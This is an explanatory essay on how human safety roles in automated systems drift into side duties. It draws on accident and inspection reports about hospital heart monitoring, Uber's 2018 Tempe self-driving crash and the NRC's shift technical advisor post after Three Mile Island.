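# How human safety roles in automated systems drift into other duties

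## What is a safety role, and when has it drifted?

Many automated systems have a person who watches the machine and steps in when it fails. Hospitals seat someone in front of the heart monitors, companies testing self-driving cars have put someone behind the wheel, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Failures are rare, so for most of a shift this person seems to have little to do, and colleagues start to see them as available for other work.

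Suppose a technician on a hospital ward watches screens showing the heart rhythms of about thirty patients in other rooms. Software analyses the rhythms and sounds alarms. She has to judge which alarms matter, catch what the software misses and get a nurse to the bed. One quiet evening the ward has no secretary, so the charge nurse asks her to answer the phone and set up charts for new admissions, since she is sitting there anyway, and nobody tells her to stop watching the screens.

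Her post is a *safety role*, one that exists so that a person can notice a dangerous failure of a system and stop, correct or report it. She is a *monitor*, the person in a safety role who watches an automated system while it runs. The phone and the charts are *side tasks*, duties that do not help a monitor detect or stop a failure. The post has undergone *role drift* if side tasks build up gradually without anyone deciding that watching the screens matters less.

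Researchers on AI oversight draw much the same line. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define oversight as supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence it. Any further duties that person holds are "not themselves part of human oversight". One of their examples is making engineering decisions, even though these can make a system safer. Tagging, where a monitor marks events in a system's log so that engineers can find them later, is a similar case. It may well prevent a future failure, but it counts as a side task because it does nothing about a failure happening now and takes up the monitor's visual attention. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, separate real-time oversight, in which someone halts or overrides a single output, from systemic oversight, in which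 developers study many outputs and redesign the system. A monitor who tags is doing systemic work during time meant for real-time oversight.

### What a monitor needs in order to step in

Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer needs four things to be effective: causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to keep paying attention), and intentions that fit the role. Gaube and colleagues give a more detailed account that includes access permissions and coordination between staff. In practice, someone who may have seconds or minutes to act must notice the problem, understand it, and have the time, authority and means to respond. These five conditions make up the *capacity to intervene*, and a side task can impair any of them.

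Most obviously, a safety monitor who takes on other duties notices less. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer searches a stream of information for cues of trouble and accumulates evidence until it warrants action. A technician with a chart open in front of her picks up fewer cues. But a monitor with no side task also misses things, for two reasons that are easy to confuse.

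The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in a person's detection of rare signals the longer they watch for them. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace its study to Mackworth's laboratory work of 1948. They explain that detections can fall because the watcher becomes worse at telling signals from non-signals, more reluctant to report a signal, or both.

*Automation complacency* occurs when a person checks an automated system less well because they have learned that it seldom fails. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines it by three conditions: a person is monitoring an automated system, they check it less often than they should, and this causes a performance failure. Complacency differs from the vigilance decrement, which grows with time on task. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* attributes complacency to overestimating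 the system's competence.

A monitor who is left undisturbed can still monitor badly. Sterz and colleagues describe a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal mind cannot help wandering, and conclude that such oversight becomes ineffective. A light extra duty might keep that person alert. The definition of a side task doesn't settle whether it would, but experimenters have tested the idea.

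A monitor who looks up in time still has to work out what state the system is in, which interventions exist and what each would do. Knowledge of the current situation goes out of date during a phone call, and a job filled with clerical work may leave little time to practise the skills involved. At a Denver hospital run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), ward clerks also served as heart-monitor technicians. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Telemetry Monitoring Issues* (2010) found that the hospital had no formal process for reassessing the clerks' skills until after a patient died in 2008. When the hospital tested clerks and nurses that October, both groups had very poor pass rates. The inspectors did not blame the clerical duties for this, and the nurses' results suggest a wider neglect of training.

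A side task can leave a monitor too little time to respond to a failure. Suppose a failure gives ten seconds of warning and the monitor needs six to grasp the situation and act. If turning back to the screen from a side task takes five seconds, the monitor will be a second too late, even after doing everything right. Sterz and colleagues note that someone with only a few seconds to react to a warning may not learn enough to act well, and that an override available for a split second may not amount to an override at all.

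Authority means permission to act. A side task can leave that permission formally intact but give the monitor a reason not to use it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who oversees a hiring system for unfairness but must also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict when the only way to remedy unfairness is to invite someone who looks weaker on paper. Similarly, an overseer who has to file a report after every override, and expects trouble justifying the override, may let a bad output through.

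The Denver hospital is a painful example of missing means. At 7:07 one morning the technician saw that a patient's heart rate was 49, below the limit his doctors had set, and phoned the ward. No one answered. A minute later the rate was 24 and falling. The technician called again, and the ward's clerk answered and went to look for the nurse. By 7:10 the rate was under 20, and a third call reached a nurse, who sent a colleague to the bed. At 7:13 the heart showed no electrical activity. The technician had noticed the problem, understood it and followed the protocol. The response on the ward failed, which is easy to overlook if one studies only the person at the screens. According to some accounts collected by the VA Office of Inspector General, two nurses could have answered the dedicated phone but waited for the clerk to do it. Other duties can also weaken the ward's response. The inspectors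 noted that nurses on this busy ward generally could not answer the phone while they were caring for other patients.

### Four forms of drift

The ward scene above shows the simplest form of drift, in which someone in a safety role takes on more duties. The technician starts answering the phone, then handles the charts, then perhaps the supply orders. Each request is small and reasonable, and no one has occasion to consider the duties together.

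A safety role can also drift when two posts are merged. When an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport in January 2025, one controller was working both the local control position and the helicopter position, according to the analysis that the US National Transportation Safety Board released ahead of its final report (NTSB, 2026). The NTSB listed the high workload of the combined positions among the causes. Air traffic controllers direct traffic rather than just watch a machine, so this case differs from those about monitors, but merging posts can affect monitors in the same way. Merging is not always a loss, though, because separate posts can have problems too. Gaube and colleagues analyzed a hiring system with two designated overseers and found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between them.

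A role can also drift without any change in its listed duties, when managers start to measure and reward the side task. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. For example, a reviewer may be employed to catch bad outputs while the manager counts cases closed per hour. The reviewer still has the authority and the means to stop the system, but after a few months knows that closing cases quickly earns a good appraisal. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the reviewer's intentions no longer fit the role.

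Finally, a safety role can remain on paper when nobody is doing the work. The cargo ship *BBC Marmara* ran aground off the west coast of Scotland in 2021. Its deck logbook, reproduced by the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), lists an ordinary seaman as lookout at the time. Marine Industry News reported that the officer of the watch was actually alone on the bridge and asleep, and that the crew had "systematically falsified" records to satisfy audits and inspections. In a safety flyer covering several accidents, MAIB (2023) expressed concern at how often crews circumvented both the dedicated night lookout and the bridge alarm meant to keep the watch officer awake. Some had come to see the alarm as a nuisance.

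### What drift is not

A *combined post* is a job that formally contains a safety role and another role from the start. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, describes hospitals with dedicated "monitor watchers" who have no direct patient care, others where bedside nurses glance at the screens between patients, and some smaller ones where intensive care nurses also watch screens for other wards. The nurses in the last arrangement hold combined posts. The Denver clerks did too. In the late 1990s their hospital reorganised, sent them on a three-day course in reading electrocardiograms and moved those who passed the test up one pay grade. The hospital deliberately added a safety duty to a clerical job, which is, if anything, the reverse of drift. A combined post may be a bad idea, and it can drift later if the other half of the job grows, but its existence alone is not evidence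 of drift.

Distraction by choice is different again, because it is a matter of individual conduct rather than assigned duties. Before the cargo ship *Priscilla* ran aground near the Pentland Firth, off northern Scotland, the officer of the watch was watching videos on his phone, according to gCaptain (2019). The VA Office of Inspector General later looked into allegations that a heart-monitor technician in the same Colorado health system as the Denver clerks had changed patients' alarm settings and put a communication device on "do not disturb".

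One accident can involve both a distracted person and an organisation that maintained the safety role badly, so the two are harder to separate than these cases suggest. gCaptain also reported the investigators' finding that reducing a ship's watch to a sole lookout needs proper assessment, and that it was not appropriate at night on *Priscilla*'s course. The annexes to the accident report by MAIB (2019) include falsified records of hours of work and rest. In the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, the NTSB included the operator's distraction by a personal phone in the probable cause and listed the company's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor.

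An organisation may also abolish a safety post openly, as airlines did with the flight engineer when two-pilot cockpits became standard. Because such a decision is visible, people can dispute it, which they cannot do when a role drifts unannounced.

### The test for drift

Four questions sort these cases:

- What did the organisation create the post to do?
- What did its holder later do?
- Who decided on the change?
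- Did anyone assess what the change would do to the safety duty?

In a clear case of drift, the first two answers differ, no one in particular decided on the change, and no one assessed it. The first question rules out a combined post, which included both jobs from the start. The third rules out distraction by choice, because the monitor alone decided, and open abolition, because the organisation decided.

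Many real cases give mixed answers. In Washington, someone in the tower must have assigned both positions to one controller, so there was a decision of a sort, but the NTSB found that there was no process for assessing risk in real time. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, US nuclear plants added a safety adviser, called the shift technical advisor, to their control rooms. The regulator itself later let plants combine that post with another. It seems better to record such answers separately than to force a yes or no, because they call for different remedies, and a missing assessment is easier to supply than a missing decision-maker.

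Years later, the hardest question to answer is often what the safety role originally was. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording each overseer's responsibilities, authority, required skills, and available time and resources. They meant it for designing and auditing oversight, but a dated copy would also provide a baseline for detecting drift.

### What counts as evidence

Job descriptions and logs are easy to obtain and good for establishing what a post was for, but they are poor evidence of what anyone did. For example, the *BBC Marmara*'s table of working arrangements included a lookout, but the table alone doesn't show whether anyone kept watch.

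Accident reports give much more detail, because investigators can interview staff and pull recordings. But no one investigates the thousands of shifts on which a technician answered forty calls and missed nothing, so accident cases over-represent failures and can't be used to estimate how often a side task leads to harm. It is also hard to isolate a side task's contribution to a single accident. The VA Office of Inspector General did not substantiate that inadequate monitoring caused two deaths in Denver, because both patients had several serious illnesses, though it warned that similar delays could matter for other patients. After the Washington collision, the NTSB described the tower as adequately staffed and said that staffing levels alone had not caused the crash, KION reported, while a controller recalled feeling "overwhelmed".

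Complaints have the same bias. An anonymous complainant at a VA hospital in Houston alleged that several patients who died might have lived if technicians had alerted nurses quickly. Inspectors for the VA Office of Inspector General's *Patient Telemetry Monitoring Concerns* (2015) examined reviews of 40 deaths and found one delayed notification, which they did not think had contributed to the death. Eighteen of the 40 patients were in hospice or comfort care, so what looked to a technician like a failure to respond may have been staff following the patient's wishes.

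Surveys and inspections by regulators better show how often drift occurs, because they cover posts where nothing has gone wrong. On the same visit, the Houston inspectors checked all nine monitored units unannounced before dawn and found that on five of them the nurse in charge was not carrying the phone that technicians relied on to reach her. This gives a rate, but only for one hospital on one morning, and it does not measure harm.

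Laboratory studies can supply the missing comparison, since an experimenter can give the same watching task to people with and without a second duty. But these studies are less realistic, because volunteers watch for an hour or so and see several failures in that time, while a monitor at work may go months without seeing one.

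## What happened to the safety operator's job at Uber?

Uber set up its Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) in 2015 to develop self-driving cars. Every ATG test car in Tempe, Arizona, had a safety operator behind the wheel, an employee whose job was to take over when the software failed. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she was pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator reacted too late.

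About five months before the crash, ATG had merged the jobs of two people in the car into one. Two NTSB reports together describe the job before the merger, after it, and after the crash: *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report on the crash, and *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report*, which covers how ATG ran its testing. The merger gave the monitor more to do and took away a colleague who might have helped, but it is much less clear that the extra work caused the death.

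### The written duties

ATG called its monitors "vehicle operators". Investigators for the NTSB listed their responsibilities, which came down to these:

- keep hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, ready to take control at any moment
- tag errors and near misses on the car's tablet
- complete driving reports, procedures and tests to collect data for the engineers
- give feedback on how the system performed
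- deal with the public as an "ambassador" for the technology

Operators also picked up Uber customers while the car drove itself. The two NTSB documents differ on whether these customers paid. ATG ended the pickups in November 2017, so carrying passengers was no longer part of the job when the crash happened.

Only the first item on the list is a safety duty. The rest are side tasks, most of which existed because the Tempe site both tested the system and supplied data to improve it. The operator's job therefore combined safety and side tasks from the start. On the road, a two-person crew, one in each front seat, kept the two kinds of work separate.

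### From two seats to one

In a two-person crew, the operator in the driver's seat watched the road. A second operator in the passenger seat followed the car's path on a laptop and wrote up anything the engineers might want to see. This "co-pilot" also helped navigate and communicated with the base operations centre. Operators trained for both seats.

The note-taking could even help the operator watch the road. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), the operator behind the wheel would ideally call out each cyclist, pedestrian and stop sign, and the colleague would check on the laptop that the system had detected it. (The NTSB describes the co-pilot calling out the road signs, so practice may have varied.) Naming every pedestrian aloud requires looking for them, and a colleague would soon notice if the calls stopped.

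In September and October 2017, ATG gave both jobs to a single operator in the driver's seat. It had fitted the cars with a tablet on which the operator could tag unusual events outside, odd behaviour by the driving system, or problems with equipment in the car. To keep the task light, ATG set the tablet to accept only tags that took one or two touches while the car was moving. Operators were to tag an event soon after it happened if driving conditions allowed.

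When an operator took control from the system, two icons appeared for ten seconds so that she could record whether the situation had been critical. During that time she had just started driving by hand and might still be dealing with whatever had gone wrong. The NTSB also pointed out that a lone operator now had to look away from the road at least occasionally to use the tablet.

Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the crash, joined ATG in June 2017 and began her training as an event tagger. She switched to working alone on 25 October.

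Uber gave two explanations for the change. It told the NTSB that the tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person, and that single operators allowed it to run more test cars. A spokeswoman told CityLab (2018) that the company could annotate each intervention from the car's logs after it returned to base. Both may be true, if operators tagged briefly on the road and other staff filled in the details later. But operators still took notes in the car, although the spokeswoman's explanation suggests they no longer did.

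The spokeswoman also said that the passenger-seat operator had never had a safety role. Two former operators told CityLab otherwise. Ryan Kelley, who had worked in Pittsburgh, said co-pilots watched the sidewalks for people about to step out, and both men said a companion helped the driver stay alert. Their accounts deserve some caution because Uber had dismissed both for safety infractions, and Kelley, who disputed his, was bitter about it. But the NTSB largely agreed with them. It described the second operator as a layer of redundancy, someone who could spot a hazard and whose presence reminded the driver of her responsibilities.

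Uber was probably right about what the job description said, but a job can contribute a good deal to safety without being described as a safety role. A company that relies on the description has no reason to ask what it will lose by cutting the job. The merger is therefore a mixed case under the test for drift. ATG openly decided to change its crews, and says it did so after testing. But it treated this as a change to note-taking, so nobody had to decide that watching the road now mattered less.

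### Miles, pay and unease

Self-driving companies were secretive, and the miles their cars drove autonomously were one of the few public signs of progress. Employees told Wired that ATG's leaders wanted operators to "crush miles" during 2017. Jonathan Barentine, who trained operators in Tempe, called the goals "purposely outrageous". By late 2017 Uber was boasting of 84,000 miles a week. CityLab, citing New York Times reporting, put the fleet's total at one million miles in September 2017 and two million by December. At 84,000 miles a week, a million miles takes about twelve weeks, so Uber drove much of its second million while moving to single operators.

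Accounts differ on how far this pressure reached individual operators. Kelley said operators never had mileage goals, but that some of his managers pushed him to cover distance and skip breaks. Uber replied that operators could rest for 10 to 15 minutes whenever they needed, without consequences.

The job paid about $20 to $24 an hour with full benefits, a middle-class wage in the area, and several operators told Wired how much they had valued it. It was also monotonous. Shifts lasted eight to ten hours, often on the same loop, and one man told CityLab that an hour or two could pass without a takeover. ATG paid bonuses for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which directly measured how well someone watched the road. Vasquez earned a bonus for the last quarter of 2017, when she began working alone.

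Staff heard different reasons for the single-operator policy. Some understood that the technology had improved, and others that Uber wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles. Uber told Wired that cost was not a factor. Outsiders would find that hard to check, though the company's statement about running more test cars describes much the same saving.

Barentine said that his colleagues in training were "very uneasy" about operators working alone. Solo operators normally tested only more mature software, he said, partly because it needs fewer takeovers. Without a partner, operators found it harder to stay off their phones. Adam Caplinger, in Pittsburgh, took a photograph at a red light on his first day alone and reported himself. Managers then showed him video of him still typing on the phone as the car drove on, which he didn't remember doing. Flavio Beltran, who had designed the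 office poster warning operators not to use their phones, photographed a plane's contrail as a colleague passed in another car. Uber fired both men, who told Wired that they would never have taken the pictures with a second person beside them.

The figures don't show whether phone use rose after the merger. ATG caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, retrained nine and dismissed nine. That period covers both crew arrangements, and the total is not broken down by date. The total is also likely to be a serious undercount. ATG had cameras facing the operators, but the NTSB found that supervisors rarely watched the video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible infraction. The company relied on operators to report one another, but the merger had removed the colleague best placed to do so.

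On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed company executives and lawyers. He wrote that some operators in the car division seemed poorly trained and had damaged cars nearly every other day in February. According to Wired, he urged Uber to put a second operator back in every car and said a much smaller fleet would make an accident far less likely. The crash came five days later. Miller's email is good evidence that people inside Uber could see the danger of single-operator testing, though not of what went wrong in the car that crashed.

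### The crash

Vasquez had been on public roads for 39 minutes, on a loop she had completed about 70 times before. The software had been in control for the last 19 minutes. It first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road.

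The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. ATG had programmed it not to brake hard for the first second of an emergency, because it was prone to false alarms and the operator was supposed to step in. The system did not alert her when that second began. To avoid radar interference, ATG had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, which left Vasquez as the only safeguard.

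The NTSB analysed video from the camera facing the operator and found that she looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, or nearly 11 of 31.5 minutes. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, and she looked down 23 times in the final three minutes. Her last look down began about 6 seconds before impact. She looked up about 1 second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

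The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, just as Herzberg entered the neighbouring lane, and needed 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop. Investigators calculated that a driver watching the road would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. The lower figure assumes that the driver saw her only after the curve, and the higher one that the driver saw her as soon as the sensors did.

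Some critics think this is the wrong comparison. Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, argued in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* that the grand jury should have compared her with other people supervising automated cars, since supervising and driving are different tasks. The website Visual Expert makes a related criticism in its long critique of the crash investigations. It accepts the NTSB's analysis of how badly people supervise self-driving cars, but argues that the agency contradicted this analysis by attributing the crash to Vasquez.

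The operator looked at the console for five of the last six seconds before the crash, so the objection is weaker than it would be if she had been watching the road and reacted slowly. Automation complacency might still explain why she looked away, and the NTSB called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of it.

### What was she looking at?

The tablet's logs show that tagging almost certainly did not draw Vasquez's eyes down before the Tempe crash, so it is not a clear case of a side task contributing to a death. A little over 19 minutes before the crash, the system disengaged, and Vasquez took control, tagged the event and switched the system back on. She did not touch the tablet again, and nothing on it required her input. She told the NTSB that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash. She could have glanced at the map on its screen without touching it, but the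 video shows her looking lower down, towards the bottom of the console.

The NTSB concluded that the safety operator was looking at her personal phone. Before the trip, the camera recorded her taking a phone from a backpack and putting it in the bottom of the console, out of view. Records from a streaming service showed that her account played a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., and the crash happened at 9:58.

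Her lawyers gave a different account. In *Demand For Dismissal*, a letter asking prosecutors to drop the case, Kratter and Morrison (2022) wrote that she was only listening to the show over the car's Bluetooth, which Uber allowed. They said the phone near her knee was her work phone. Uber required operators to monitor it constantly for messages from headquarters on Slack, a workplace chat program. They argued that anyone could tell the phones apart on the video, because the work phone's case was black and the personal phone's was metallic gold.

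Communicating with the base had been one of the co-pilot's duties. If Vasquez was looking at Slack messages that had replaced that contact, then merging the two jobs gave the task to the driver, and a side task did take her eyes off the road. This connection is an inference from the NTSB's description of the old crew and does not appear in the letter.

There are reasons to be sceptical of the defence account:

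- Vasquez had told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse and her work phone on the passenger seat. Her lawyers put the personal phone on the passenger seat and the work phone by her knee.
- The written list of duties does not mention monitoring messages, and ATG treated any physical use of a phone while operating a test car as grounds for dismissal. Managers may have expected something in practice that their own rules forbade, but that needs evidence.
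- The lawyers were arguing for a client who faced a charge of negligent homicide.

The evidence on the other side has gaps too. A streaming record doesn't show whether someone watched a show or only listened to it, and the phone in the console was out of the camera's view. In a passage that Kratter and Morrison quote, prosecutors responded to the analysis of the two phones without rebutting it, saying that the defence was free to present its "alternative account" at trial. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, so there was no trial. Records of when Slack messages arrived and when she opened them would probably do more to resolve the question than further argument about the video.

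On either account, a second operator would probably have helped. If Vasquez spent a third of the drive watching television, the presence of a colleague in the next seat would have discouraged it. If she was reading messages from headquarters, the colleague could have read them for her. A second person might also have seen Herzberg, although someone typing on a laptop could have missed her. Raj Rajkumar, who led autonomous vehicle research at Carnegie Mellon University, told CityLab soon after the crash that, by his calculations, Vasquez might have avoided it if she had seen Herzberg half a second earlier.

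The NTSB's findings support this more limited claim. The agency concluded that removing the second operator increased the demands on the remaining one and reduced redundancy, and that ATG's weak supervision of its operators made this worse. Its statement of probable cause does not mention the merger, and the agency never suggested that tagging distracted Vasquez before the crash.

### The safety manager who ran operations

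ATG had also combined two jobs at management level. It had a technical team for system safety but no separate division for operational safety, and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations ran the test programme and also acted as safety manager but, according to the NTSB, had no experience in safety management.

This merger made the person best placed to object to the crew change on safety grounds also responsible for the operation that stood to gain from it. The problem was unrelated to attention or reaction time. A safety manager typically assesses operational risks, and the crew change, which ATG described as an operational decision that would put more cars on the road, called for such an assessment. The manager may have weighed the question conscientiously, but the structure gave nobody else the job of checking.

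In a statement attached to the NTSB report, vice chairman Bruce Landsberg similarly attributed automation complacency to the whole organisation, though investigators usually apply the term to the person at the controls. He was describing ATG's decision to do without a dedicated observer because testing was going well and tagging had become easier.

### What Uber changed afterwards

ATG stopped all testing on public roads after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. By the time it resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, it had reversed both mergers.

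Every test car again had two people in it, now called "mission specialists", and carried no passengers. The specialist in the driver's seat only had to watch the road and the system and take over in an emergency. The one in the passenger seat did the tagging and served as a second monitor. Uber had insisted in March 2018 that the person in the passenger seat had never had a safety role, but by December it had assigned that person one in writing.

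ATG also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and required a break after two hours. A new camera tracked where the driver was looking. If she looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to her supervisor, who reviewed the video. Supervisors had rarely reviewed such footage before the crash. ATG said it used the system for coaching.

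ATG created a separate safety department under a new head with long experience in the field. It moved the operational safety and training teams from the operations department into the new one and made them independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars. Any employee could now report a concern and ask for testing to stop, which gave warnings like Miller's a formal route. According to the NTSB, outside reviewers hired by Uber also recommended that managers check that every position had a complete, up-to-date job description. Such descriptions would give later managers a baseline for detecting drift.

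The NTSB judged that these changes "begin" to address the problems, which seems about right. ATG changed the software, the crews, the supervision and the management at the same time, so nobody could say how much each change contributed. It had also shrunk the programme. The cars that had covered Tempe at up to 45 mph now drove a one-mile loop near ATG's headquarters at no more than 25 mph. Keeping two people in each car is much easier at that scale than at 84,000 miles a week.

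## What happened to the safety adviser in nuclear control rooms?

After the Three Mile Island accident of 28 March 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required every nuclear plant to have an engineer called the shift technical advisor. The NRC created the post for safety alone and put that purpose in writing, so no plant could argue that the adviser had never held a safety role, as Uber could about its passenger-seat operators in 2018. By the early 1990s, some plants had nonetheless merged the post with an operator's job, at least one expected the adviser to lead the fire brigade, and others let the adviser wait elsewhere on the site until called.

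### Why the adviser needed free hands

During the accident, the operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling water. NRC staff concluded from several studies that crews had to get better at recognising and diagnosing abnormal events. According to Doane (2021), in *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design*, the remedy was to require each plant, from 1 January 1980, to have someone on duty with a degree in science or engineering, or the equivalent, and training in how that plant behaves in an accident. In an emergency, this adviser would help the shift supervisor, who ran the plant, work out what was happening and how to end it or limit the harm. The adviser was to have "no duties or responsibilities for manipulation of controls or command of operations".

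Operators in an emergency are busy following procedures, starting pumps, and watching the instruments that matter for their current step. Once they have agreed on an explanation for what is happening, they tend to stick with it. Someone with no steps to carry out can check that explanation against the most important readings, such as those for core cooling, and challenge it if they don't fit.

In *Perspective on an Independent Shift Technical Advisor*, Bley draws on some fifty years around reactors to make this case. He was a member of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which advises the NRC. In the US Navy, he had read many incident reports in which senior officers who were only observing gave the operators a hint that helped them end an escalating event. When the officers took over instead, things often went badly. This is one man's interpretation, and Bley concedes that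 event reports cannot prove another observer would have changed the outcome.

His main example, a fire at the H. B. Robinson plant in 2010, has a similar limit. Operators failed to recognise that the reactor was cooling down too much, which they blamed on simulator training for a similar-looking sequence. US plants had been required to have advisers for thirty years by then, so the fire is better evidence of how crews get stuck on a wrong reading of events than of how well the adviser's post works.

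The adviser could not touch the controls or give orders, so the only way to intervene was to persuade the supervisor. That required the crew's trust and up-to-date knowledge of the plant, and many advisers lacked one or the other.

The NRC's instructions also had two gaps. The ban on operating duties covered controls and command, but did not mention fires or telephones. The NRC meant the post to be temporary, and wrote in 1980 that plants might drop it once they had better-qualified supervisors and senior operators and better control rooms. According to Doane, the NRC never specified how much better, so nobody could tell when the post was no longer needed.

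### An adviser nobody consulted

In April 1981, sixteen months after the deadline, the NRC told plants that they were not using their advisers as it had envisioned. According to *The Role of Shift Technical Advisors and Importance of Reporting Operational Events* (1981), NRC inspectors had found that crews did not routinely ask for the adviser's opinion when they found a potential safety problem, and that plant procedures often did not properly define the adviser's duties.

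An engineer whom nobody consults and who has no fixed duties is an obvious person to ask when something else needs doing, though the inspectors did not report that advisers were doing other people's work.

The second half of the same circular covered the reports plants must make to the NRC and other government offices during an event. The NRC insisted that reporting must not interfere with handling the event, and that each shift needed enough people for both. A decade later, some plants were meeting the reporting requirement by making the adviser the communicator.

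### Why the NRC wanted to merge the jobs

The NRC spent the next few years deciding whether plants needed a separate engineer. It planned to base the decision partly on an analysis of the tasks involved and partly on experience with advisers, according to its *Task HF1 Staffing and Qualifications*. A study of that experience appeared in 1984. In October 1985 the NRC published a policy that let a plant either keep a dedicated adviser or give the adviser's duties to one of the senior reactor operators already required on each shift. These operators are licensed to direct the people at the controls.

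The NRC's *Policy Statement on Engineering Expertise on Shift* (1986), a letter to all plants, encouraged them to move towards the dual role, with the shift supervisor eventually holding it. Plants that kept a dedicated adviser were to involve that person more in the shift's work by having them read the plant logs, attend handovers and training, and keep track of the equipment's condition.

Partlow (1992), in *Collateral Duties of Shift Engineer (Shift Technical Adviser) as Fire Brigade Leader*, enclosed a staff paper that explains the preference. A senior operator knows every aspect of running the plant, has long experience at that site, and works and trains with the crew, so the crew may take a senior operator's advice more seriously. This is a good argument, because a recent graduate who sees the right answer can't prevent anything if the supervisor won't listen. The staff also noted that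 at several plants with dedicated advisers, other employees seemed to lack confidence in them.

The people involved knew that the change would take away the adviser's independence. In 1983, the NRC's advisory committee observed that an earlier version of the proposal moved away from an adviser independent of the operating staff, but endorsed it anyway. One member, Jesse Ebersole, dissented the following year. In a passage that Bley quotes, Ebersole wrote that a third party's views would clearly have prevented some accidents, and that giving senior operators engineering training did not replace those views.

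Ebersole's objection applies most strongly to the arrangement the NRC preferred, in which the shift supervisor was also the adviser. The adviser's job was to advise the supervisor, so combining the posts gave the crew an engineer but left nobody to tell the supervisor that the diagnosis was wrong. The commissioners do not seem to have resolved this conflict. In 1985 they encouraged plants to combine the posts, but in a 1989 policy statement they praised the adviser's post for providing an "independent" assessment of accidents.

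### What plants were doing by 1991

NRC staff surveyed the plants in May 1991, after a series of events had made them doubt that the policy was working. Partlow's enclosure gives the results:

- 32 reactor units used only the dual role.
- 79 units used a dedicated adviser.
- At 20 of those 79, the adviser was on call and spent much of the shift outside the control room.
- At 15 units with dedicated advisers, the adviser's responsibilities did not include both reading the plant logs and attending handovers.

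Fewer than a third of the 79 units (which the NRC calls "sites" in a later summary) had adopted the NRC's preferred arrangement after more than five years. Some plants had also not made the changes they had told the NRC they would make.

An on-call adviser generally had ten minutes to reach the control room after something went wrong. Some were on call for 24 hours at a time and had somewhere to sleep at the plant. NRC staff had accepted this arrangement, believing that an adviser who arrived within ten minutes could do the job. By 1992 they thought the arrangement did not meet the intent of the policy, because someone arriving from outside the control room might not know which equipment was out of service or what the crew had already tried. At several plants the technical specifications, which form part of the operating licence, described the adviser as a member of the shift, but in practice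 the adviser was on call.

When a senior operator with the dual role switched to being the adviser during an event, the rest of the crew could be left with barely enough people to direct the response, read the procedures and work the controls. Some plants also gave the dual-role adviser extra jobs, such as notifying outside authorities. The staff concluded that one person could find it hard to carry out emergency procedures within the chain of command and stand back to assess the "big picture" at the same time.

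Keeping the adviser in the room did not solve this either. The Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway, later compared three arrangements in simulated events: the adviser shared the senior operator's desk, sat at the next desk with separate displays, or sat in another room with displays. According to Bley's summary, the researchers saw groupthink, the tendency of a close group to stop questioning its own view, in both arrangements where the adviser sat with the crew, but not when the adviser was in another room. Senior operators often used a nearby adviser as an extra operator. The crews liked the help, although it made the adviser less independent.

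This was a single follow-up study in a simulator, but it suggests that a safety role can turn into another job during one emergency, even when everyone acts sensibly. For the on-call advisers of 1991, distance may have been less of a problem than not knowing what the plant was doing, since the Halden adviser in the other room could follow the plant on screens throughout.

### The fire brigade and the telephone

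Vermont Yankee, a nuclear plant in New England, made its adviser the leader of the fire brigade. If an event involved a fire, the adviser would go and fight it instead of assessing the reactor. The owner defended this to the NRC in meetings and letters over about a year and a half, arguing that it made the best use of the adviser's knowledge.

NRC staff disagreed. A fire can damage equipment and cause the kind of event that needs an adviser, so one person could be needed for both duties at once. In April 1992 Partlow told the owner that the duties were incompatible, but that the NRC would take no further action for the time being because its staff were reviewing the policy for all plants.

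The adviser's competing duty at Vermont Yankee was firefighting, which is necessary safety work, unlike the tagging that Uber's operators did. In a quiet hour, an adviser could probably have done a good deal of other work without much harm, as long as it left time to keep up with the state of the plant. The conflict arose in an emergency, when someone was needed on the fire brigade, on the telephone and with the supervisor at the same time.

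*Shift Staffing at Nuclear Power Plants* (1991), the NRC's Information Notice 91-77, describes two events that year that showed how quickly a shift could run out of people. In one of them, at Maine Yankee in April, hydrogen caught fire in the main generator. The crew had to staff the fire brigade while dealing with the plant, and under the heavy workload they failed to notify some key emergency staff.

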